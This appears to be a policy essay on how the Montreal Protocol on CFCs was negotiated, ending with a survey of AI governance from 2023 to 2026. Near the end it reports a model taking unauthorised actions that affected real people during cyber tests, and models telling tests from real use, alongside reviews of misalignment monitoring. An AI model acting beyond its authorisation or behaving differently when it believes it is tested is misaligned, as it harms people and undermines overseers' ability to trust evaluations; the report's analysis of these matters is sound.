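Mack McFarland of DuPont was the panel's only member from industry. A 1986 review by Joe Steed had persuaded the company to accept a limit on CFCs, but during the 1987 talks it still argued that the science justified only a limit on production, not an immediate cut. As soon as the panel published, McFarland and Steed advised the head of DuPont's CFC division to end production almost completely. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, senior managers agreed in less than a week, and DuPont's policy statement is dated 24 March.

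One DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed money that week, but the company had other reasons to hurry. Its managers expected the panel's findings to bring faster regulation anyway, and the vice-president for external affairs warned that a rival might announce a phase-out first and take the credit. According to Falkner, CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue.

ICI, the British producer, treated the news as unremarkable. Its representative Mike Harris said it had "been quite clear that ultimately there won't be any fully halogenated CFCs around". By July 1988 ICI had a pilot plant for substitutes in Widnes and planned to have 200 scientists and technicians working on them by 1990. It told MPs that toxicity tests alone would take at least five years.

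ICI moved quickly towards hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), CFC substitutes that contain no chlorine. DuPont and France's Atochem developed HFCs too, but they also expanded production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. Governments later divided over HCFCs in much the same way.

### Britain's change of policy

The Commons debated the Protocol on 12 July 1988. In a summary released on 14 June, Britain's Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, an independent panel of scientists advising the environment department, had called it virtually certain that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole and warned of worse losses unless governments greatly reduced or ended emissions. The Commons Environment Committee had recommended an 85 per cent cut. Colin Moynihan, the junior environment minister, said the first priority was to bring the Protocol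 into force on 1 January 1989, after which governments could review it.

Moynihan also denied that Britain had argued for smaller cuts than its partners in 1987. He said Britain had wanted a comprehensive limit while the Americans wanted bans on particular uses. This was a fair account of 1985 but not of the final talks. By November 1986 the Americans were proposing cuts of up to 95 per cent across all uses. He accepted that Britain had at one point wanted 90 per cent ratification before the Protocol took effect, which, as Roberts pointed out, would have given the Soviet Union a veto.

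Some MPs still doubted the science. Gordon Oakes, whose constituency included ICI's large CFC plant at Runcorn, said he could not believe that his deodorant had made a hole over the Antarctic. But the spray-can industry had already announced that it would stop all non-essential use of CFCs by the end of 1989. Sprays accounted for over 60 per cent of British CFC use. If nine-tenths of that ended, total British use would fall by about 54 per cent, more than the Protocol required and almost a decade early.

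Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher changed the government's tone that autumn. On 27 September she spoke to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, about the ozone hole, global warming and acid rain. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* cites a press report of 2 October that her party was planning a "Green Bill". In the same week as the speech, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency called for a total ban on CFCs. In March 1989 the British government held an international conference, "Saving the Ozone Layer", where 120 countries agreed that CFCs should be eliminated. The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Substances depleting the ozone layer* (2012), a chapter of the manual Farmer edited, treats this conference as the sign of a significant shift in British policy.

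### The Community's decision and the London amendments

The Council did not put the Protocol into Community law until 14 October 1988. Most member states could ratify together only after that, and they did so in time for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989.

In early March 1989, days before the London conference, ministers went much further. West Germany wanted to end CFC use by 1995 and the Commission proposed 1997, while Britain, France and Spain held out for 2000. According to Falkner, the ministers agreed to ban the Protocol's five CFCs by 2000 and to seek a worldwide phase-out from 1997. President Bush announced the next day that the United States would also stop by 2000 if safe substitutes were available. That May the parties to the Protocol met for the first time, in Helsinki, and adopted a non-binding declaration.

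Two developments made an earlier phase-out date look practical. European spray fillers switched to hydrocarbon propellants, as American fillers had in the 1970s, after firms such as Johnson Wax began to advertise "ozone friendly" products. By the end of the 1980s most Community countries were on course to cut CFC use in sprays by 90 per cent by the end of 1990. In 1989 UNEP's technology panel, which included industry experts, also concluded that industry could cut use of the five CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000.

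The parties amended the Protocol in London in June 1990. The Community asked for a phase-out by 1997, but the United States and Japan preferred 2000, and the parties agreed on 2000. The amendments also added methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, two chlorine compounds that industry used as solvents and raw materials. For HCFCs, the parties set only a non-binding end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible.

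The parties also had to persuade developing countries to join. In the Commons debate, the Conservative MP Michael Stern had warned that the Protocol allowed such countries up to half a kilogram of new CFC production per person, which for China alone came to about half of existing world output. Developing countries pointed out that industrial countries used more than 80 per cent of all CFCs, and asked for help with the cost of giving them up. The London meeting set up a multilateral fund for this purpose, but industrial countries refused to force their companies to license the new technology.

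Ministers soon moved the deadline again. The table gives the successive dates for ending CFC production, apart from exempted uses. It draws on Falkner and on Kupferberg (1994), in *Fixin' a Hole*.

| Decision | Date agreed | End of CFC production |
|---|---|---|
| Community ministers | March 1989 | 2000 |
| London amendments | June 1990 | 2000 |
| Community Regulation 594/91 | March 1991 | June 1997 |
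| Copenhagen amendments | November 1992 | Start of 1996 |
| Community Regulation 3952/92 | December 1992 | End of 1994 |

In 1994 Hoechst, West Germany's largest producer, became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs. DuPont had planned to stop that year too, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because 140 million cars still had air conditioners that needed CFCs.

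### What governments agreed before they had proof

About two weeks after the signing in Montreal, scientists announced the decisive evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole. By then the Community had offered a production freeze, accepted a first cut and agreed to an automatic 50 per cent cut. American producers had accepted international limits a year earlier. Governments had therefore agreed to halve CFC use based on model forecasts and an ozone hole whose cause scientists still disputed.

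The governments that had resisted controls committed to a complete phase-out only after the Antarctic results of September 1987 proved that CFCs were destroying ozone. DuPont's announcement of March 1988 also came after that proof. West Germany, however, was already striving to eliminate CFCs by 2000 four months before the results, according to a May 1987 *Nature* headline cited by Haas.

Comparing West Germany and Britain helps test the explanations, because both had large CFC producers and were bound by the same Community rules. The table shows when the main actors in each country moved.

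| | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Government publicly favours severe restrictions | April 1987 | Autumn 1988 |
| Spray-can industry agrees to cut CFCs | Before the Montreal conference | By July 1988 |
| Largest producer accepts the end of CFCs | Hoechst, December 1988 | ICI, by April 1988 |
| End date the government sought in the Community | 1995 | 2000 |

### The scientists' network

Haas, a political scientist, gives most of the credit to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of specialists in several countries who agree on a problem's cause and what to do about it. He based the argument on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. In his account, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, advised governments and manufacturers, and in some places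 gained control of decisions. By winning over the United States and DuPont, they changed the conditions under which everyone else had to decide.

If he is right, policy should change soon after a new scientific assessment, and first where the network has most access. The events of 1988 fit this prediction well. Two scientists brought the trends report to DuPont's managers, who reversed company policy within days. In Britain, Thatcher's speech came three months after the review group's summary. The argument would also explain why the talks failed in 1985 and succeeded in 1987. In 1985 each side drew its own conclusions from the CCOL's short reports, but over the next two years scientists from both camps wrote a joint assessment and compared their models at Würzburg.

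Haas has more difficulty explaining why Britain moved later than West Germany. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole and helped write the joint assessment, so the network had at least as much access in Britain. At the April 1987 session, the West German delegate conceded that there was no strict proof of harm but argued for severe restrictions anyway. He and the British disagreed about how much proof a government needs, which a scientific assessment cannot settle.

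The scientists did not determine the size of the cut either, since governments agreed to much less than the 85 per cent needed to stabilise CFCs in the atmosphere. Robert Watson of NASA, one of the network's most influential members, had also asked negotiators to disregard the Antarctic ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe nevertheless consider the hole a political trigger that helped to produce the treaty, because its image frightened the public in a way that a declining trend could not, even though scientists still disagreed about its cause.

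### Vulnerability and cost

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer a simpler theory based on national interest in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994). They sort countries by how much an environmental problem would hurt them and how much reducing it would cost them.

| | Cutting is cheap | Cutting is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Country is vulnerable | Pusher | Intermediate |
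| Country is less vulnerable | Bystander | Dragger |

"The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy" uses skin cancer rates as a sign of vulnerability to ozone loss and measures the costs of controls against the size of the economy. The Nordic countries fit its category of "pushers", states with high vulnerability and low costs, because their people are mostly fair-skinned and they had little to lose from a ban on CFC sprays. Denmark, which had no CFC producers, was the keenest supporter of controls inside the Community, as the theory would predict.

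The larger countries fit the theory less well. Under it, West Germany is a dragger and the United States an intermediate, yet both supported large reductions by the end of the talks. One possible explanation is that cutting CFCs becomes less expensive as technology improves. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta cite Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who observed that Bonn announced a 1995 phase-out only after concluding that substitutes were almost ready for commercial use.

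That explanation fits 1989 and 1990 but not April 1987. Less than a year earlier, DuPont had said it could not yet manufacture its substitutes successfully. Converting spray cans, the cheap part of the change, had been possible since the 1970s and cost no less in 1987 than in 1985. If interests explain the timing, governments must have changed their view of the danger. The ozone hole gave them a reason to, as did new two-dimensional models, which predicted larger losses over northern Europe than over the tropics. The theory fits much better after March 1988, when Britain learned that ozone had already thinned at its own latitude and when its spray industry was about to convert.

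Sunstein applies similar reasoning to the United States in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, arguing that it supported the Protocol because a purely domestic comparison of costs and benefits favoured it. This helps explain why Washington accepted limits that would cost its own industry, but not why the Community changed its position.

### Producers and their substitutes

Maxwell and Briscoe explain the treaty largely by DuPont's interest in replacing an unprofitable product with more expensive ones. Falkner adds that companies had what he calls technological power, because governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves and so depended on the producers to tell them what was possible and by when. Both accounts imply that a government will favour stricter limits once its leading producer is ready for them.

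The best evidence that governments' positions followed their companies' interests comes from after 1988. At the London meeting, the Community asked for a CFC phase-out by 1997, at a time when Hoechst was ready for an early date. The United States asked for 2000, while DuPont doubted that it could manage 1997. The dispute over HCFCs followed company strategy even more closely. Britain's ICI had concentrated on HFCs, and most European governments came to favour early limits on HCFCs. France, where Atochem had invested in HCFCs, sided with the United States in seeking more time. Falkner describes this as a near reversal of the roles of the mid-1980s.

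The argument is weaker for 1987, when European governments signed up to a much stricter limit than their producers wanted. The order of events in Britain fits the theory, since ICI had accepted the end of CFCs some months before Thatcher changed the government's tone. Falkner attributes West Germany's leadership in the Community to the shift at Hoechst, but the order of events there does not fit. The government had called for severe restrictions twenty months before Hoechst accepted a phase-out in December 1988, and a parliamentary commission had already called for a 95 per cent cut. Hoechst announced its 1995 target in April 1989, a month after Community ministers had made their decision. The company could have strengthened the Community's negotiating position in London in 1990, but in 1988 it was following German politics.

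Falkner also argues that DuPont's decision of March 1988 mattered in its own right, because the trends report did not oblige the company to do anything and most CFC users went on resisting. He is right that the report did not oblige DuPont to act, but nine days after the panel published it, the company abandoned a position it had held for eighteen months. DuPont was ready to move because of its lead in substitutes, and the report prompted it to do so then.

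Producers gained less than they expected from the change. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip cleaning, and world use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Spray fillers chose cheaper hydrocarbons over HCFCs. In 1990 the US Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs and set limits on HCFCs. These setbacks are consistent with the theory, which concerns what producers hoped for when they chose their policy, but they show that the firms using CFCs also influenced the speed of the phase-out. Because spray fillers had converted so quickly, European ministers could consider much tighter limits in 1990 than they had expected to.

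### Losses, gains and Community rules

Berejekian (1997), in *The Gains Debate*, tested prospect theory on the Community. This psychological theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they avoid risks when facing gains but take them to avoid losses. Berejekian extends this to governments, arguing that those facing gains focus on their own benefit, while those facing losses take more risks and worry about how they compare with their rivals. He concludes that the model correctly predicts both when the Community changed its preferences and what it then wanted.

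The events can fit an explanation based on whether the Community saw new limits as a loss or a gain. In 1985, any new limit was a loss compared with the rules of 1980. The Community risked damage to the ozone layer while complaining that a spray ban would cost European firms money and American firms nothing. By the spring of 1987, the US Congress was considering trade restrictions, and a moderate treaty could look like a safe gain by comparison.

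But the reference point could just as well lie elsewhere. The same restrictions threatened European exports, so the Community could be said to have faced a loss in 1987, in which case it should have gambled again by holding out. Without separate evidence of what ministers compared the treaty with, the theory fits either result. It also treats twelve governments as one. A spray ban was hardly a loss for Denmark, which had already halved its use, and the theory does not explain why West Germany moved before Britain.

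Other scholars look at the Community's institutions. Oberthür (1999), in *The EU as an International Actor*, describes a laggard of the mid-1980s that became a partial leader in the 1990s, and finds that it led more consistently on subjects where European legislation already existed. Events from 1988 support this finding. Once the Council had a regulation on CFCs, it could tighten the dates at home and then press for the same dates abroad, as it did in 1990 and 1992. But the Community also had legislation in 1983 and used its common position to resist stricter limits, so common rules did not by themselves make it ambitious.

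The Community's institutions also explain its delay better than its change of policy. Falkner, citing Jachtenfuchs's *The European Community and the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990), notes that the Community took more than a year to turn the Protocol into its own law. The unanimity rule gave Britain and France a veto in 1985, 1987 and 1989, so it cannot by itself explain why they used the veto in 1985 but gave way in 1987 and 1989.

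The Institute for European Environmental Policy makes the strongest case for the Community's role. It suggests that without the Community, governments would have adopted the Toronto Group's spray-can protocol in 1985, several important countries would have stayed out, and the treaty would have needed complete revision after the discovery of the ozone hole. Instead, the Community brought in twelve industrial countries as a group and contributed the idea of limiting total supply, which the Americans took up in a much stricter form in 1986.

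The point about supply is fair, but the rest is less certain. By the Commission's own figures, a worldwide spray ban would have cut CFC releases up to 2000 by about a quarter. Governments would have had to revise a 1985 treaty, but they also revised the Montreal Protocol within three years.

### Diplomacy and hindsight

Benedick stresses negotiation, including the workshops, the visits to capitals, American pressure and Tolba's mediation. He led one of the delegations, so his account of what diplomacy achieved needs checking against the dates.

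Haas's explanation rests partly on a change in the committee that prepared the Community's positions, which was made up of the previous, current and next holders of the presidency. Britain left it on 1 July 1987 and West Germany joined. Haas notes that this made stricter proposals easier to put forward, although Britain could still block them in the full Council. But the change came just after the Brussels talks that produced the 50 per cent cut, so at most it helped to keep that figure in the text.

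Benedick also told Senator John Chafee at a May 1987 hearing that the trade bills before Congress had helped the negotiations. Chafee was asking about his own bills, so Benedick had reason to be polite.

Diplomacy is one good explanation for why negotiations succeeded in 1987 after failing in 1985. Once the Americans proposed cuts that would also cost their own industries, the Community could no longer say that it alone would pay, and Tolba had a basis for mediation. American pressure cannot explain the Community's position after the treaty, however, because by 1990 the Community was the one asking for an earlier phase-out date.

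Recent writing tends to make the outcome look easier than it was. For *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by the Swiss foundation Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), the journalist Daniel Saraga interviewed Haas and four other scholars. Saraga attributes the success to solid science that few disputed, substitutes close at hand and a small number of producers. He also wrongly dates the discovery of the hole to two months after the signing of the Protocol. The British team had published its findings more than two years before the signing.

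The small number of producers did help. The science was much less settled in 1987 than Saraga suggests, and his description fits the London meeting better. Substitutes were available for sprays but not for refrigerators. Falkner reports that in 1988 the industry did not expect to sell HFC-134a, its main replacement refrigerant, before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start commercial production by the end of 1990. Some of the technical obstacles that the Community's defenders had cited shrank once producers had a reason to spend money on them.

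Frank Biermann of Utrecht University told Saraga that it remains unclear whether the fund for developing countries or the trade restrictions did more to bring countries into the Protocol. Of the two, only the trade restrictions could have influenced the Community's decision to sign, because governments created the fund in June 1990, almost three years later. The question remains open for countries that joined later, such as those Stern had worried about.

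Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, cites the Protocol and its 2016 amendment on HFCs as proof that governments can act quickly on some climate pollutants. After agreeing to a 50 per cent cut in 1987, governments took less than three years to move to a phase-out, though they had needed thirteen years from Molina and Rowland's paper to agree on any international limit. Haas told Saraga that people in the United States nonetheless felt that Montreal had gone too fast. He believes this is why governments designed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on global warming, to work slowly, with politicians and diplomats writing its summaries.

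## How governments have read AI risk differently, 2023 to 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) now has two international scientific assessments of its own, and governments disagree about how much to rely on them. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, at first about the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Researchers fear that these models could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that future models could escape human control.

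### Four summits

The table shows who endorsed the main text of each summit and what the text contained about severe harm.

| Summit | Endorsed by | On severe harm | Major AI powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union (EU) | Potential for catastrophic harm | None |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Plan to define thresholds for severe risk | China |
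| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No thresholds, general support for safety | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU | General support for secure and trustworthy AI | None |

The United States and China both joined the declaration at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government (2023). Chambers reported in *Technology Record* that the signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI models. A paragraph in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. It encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not oblige them to do anything.

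The leaders' declaration from the Seoul summit described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Ministers went further the next day in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), agreeing to work out shared thresholds at which a model would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. FE News' *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the examples of models that help people acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that can evade human oversight. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting, but China did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

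In Paris, governments turned to access, jobs and the environment. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) commended the two earlier summits but did not take up the thresholds. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported that China signed, and ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

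Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for almost opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Vance was mainly criticizing European law, since the statement was not binding.

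The United States returned to the list of signatories in New Delhi. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 signatory countries when the declaration was released and found no concrete commitments in it. A few days later there were 89, including every member of the G7, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, a position that was compatible with endorsing the declaration because it imposed no obligations.

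Leading AI companies also voluntarily committed in New Delhi to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Fortune (2026) describes these as safety commitments, though neither has much to do with catastrophic harm.

### Current law and policy

American federal policy relies on voluntary cooperation. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new order sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

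The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gives the national standards institute a consultative role, and does not mention testing. The institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the order's arrangement would connect with these agreements.

The EU's binding AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A model normally falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delays the Act's separate rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months.

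Britain has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models with the developers' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, for the first time did not submit a new model to the institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic gave the model only to American testers before releasing it. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra the same week.

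British ministers have sent mixed signals since then. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should cover. The same month, ministers proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let them inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to stop a dangerous system.

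Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that countries urgently needed to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a news release from the Prime Minister's Office. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law. It plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue that agreement.

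China regulates AI services and also promotes them. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment, mainly to control content. In September 2025 Chinese standards officials published a second version of their AI safety framework, which lists loss of human control among the risks. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening monitoring of its risks.

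China presents itself abroad as a partner to countries that want their own AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement. No Western country took part. Participants in a policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the body was more about appearances than clear commitments.

### Danger and cost

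Ministers who resist AI laws tend to argue that a law would be expensive or would help a rival, and rarely argue that severe harm is unlikely.

The clearest example is British. A week after Burnham's call for humans to remain in control, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models. He called such a law "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'*). He objected to what Britain would lose by acting alone, without disputing the danger, so his objection would apply equally if severe harm were certain.

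Britain may not be able to keep its access by avoiding an AI law. It had no such law when Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad, so the British government did not control the decision.

American officials also treat some models as dangerous. Jones reports that in the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department warned that users could get round the safeguards in Anthropic's models, and that the administration temporarily banned their export. The administration would not have done this if it thought the risks imaginary. But the ban was a response to misuse and foreign access, so it is weak evidence of how likely American officials think a loss of human control is. It is also consistent with Vance's speech in Paris, because it kept the technology from others without creating a licensing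 system at home.

Rivalry also influences which groups countries join. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals, which Fortune describes as part of an effort to counter China. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 members, including the EU, Britain and India, which joined during its own summit in February. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

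There is also disagreement about likelihood, but it is easier to find among experts than in government statements. None of the four summit declarations gives a probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Jones. Participants in the dialogue disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before there was evidence of human-level AI. Some thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds.

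### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific assessment to give governments a common starting point. Ministers described it to the UK Parliament as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and AI pioneer. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, which published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, advised by a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

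The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, found that models had kept improving, especially at mathematics, programming and working on their own, but still failed at some simple tasks. It also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which made good test results weaker evidence of safety. Several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

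The experts disagreed most about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the consequences would be. They agreed that the systems of early 2026 lacked the capabilities to cause it, though these were improving. Economists among them also disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for those that AI replaced.

Part of the argument is about when to act. The assessment describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless rules and governments that wait for proof may act too late. It leaves governments to decide which mistake would be worse.

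### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a second assessment, creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The secretary-general, António Guterres, then chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates.

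The United States opposed the appointments, asked for a recorded vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. According to the United Nations record, Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that the Assembly had held a vote. Guterres told the Assembly that the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", according to AP (2026).

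Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two assessments are not fully independent of each other. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues list its main findings:

- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.
- The length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, which means it grows roughly three- to eightfold each year.
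- Methods for controlling these agents reliably are lagging behind.
- There are documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health problems.

Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

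The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, in which governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments are more immediately worried that they will have no share in the technology.

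The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Which governments use the findings

The EU's representative in Geneva called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The American representative, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The United States sent a working-level official to the meeting, which more than 60 ministers attended.

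*Time* magazine reported that the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* but declined to back the final text, which Britain, China and the EU supported. The United States had backed the January 2025 edition, completed under President Biden.

Some American states depart from federal policy. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report serious incidents, draws on the *International AI Safety Report* and a study by the state's own experts. New York and California have worked together on a common definition of an AI incident.

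According to participants in the dialogue, Chinese lawmakers have adopted the report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Officials now organise some of their monitoring by these categories. Fudan University's centre for AI governance describes the UN panel's work as a factual baseline that all countries can refer to. Adopting the categories shows that China takes the framework seriously, but not that it accepts the more alarming estimates, because a government can use the categories without taking a view on how likely each risk is.

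### Disagreements over the same evidence

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, and outside assessors have begun to review it. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. METR agreed with most of the conclusions but often found the supporting arguments too weak.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment running unnoticed through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its conclusion depended mostly on the first two claims.

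In October, METR staff examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

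This difference in reasoning matters more than the shared conclusion. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they are now.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not block publication or remove anything.

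METR found similar problems with Anthropic's claims about AI that automates AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this risk. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

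By then METR had much wider access to Anthropic's data but could publish less of what it saw. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could still publish its overall conclusions. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. Without that evidence, no outside government can check which interpretation is better.

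Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic also disagreed over an incident in the institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations found that newer models behaved better. They differed over whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models had only recognised the test, their better behaviour would be a poor guide to how they would behave in real use. The institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that evaluators treat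 bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that the situation is simulated.

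## Where the ozone comparison helps with AI and where it fails

Writers on AI have cited the Montreal Protocol since at least 2023, usually as proof that governments can agree to restrict a profitable technology. Other proposals for international AI institutions draw on nuclear governance or on the international bodies for aviation and climate science, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

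### Published comparisons

In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a halt to the most advanced AI development, starting with national moratoria that could grow into a treaty. It cited the world's move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, listed the Montreal Protocol beside arms control agreements in support of a ban on large AI training runs. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. He cites these precedents only to show that governments have done comparable things before.

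*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) draws most closely on the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention committed countries to research and left the limits to a later protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order and proposes reversing it. Countries would immediately limit the computing power used in training, then spend up to five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

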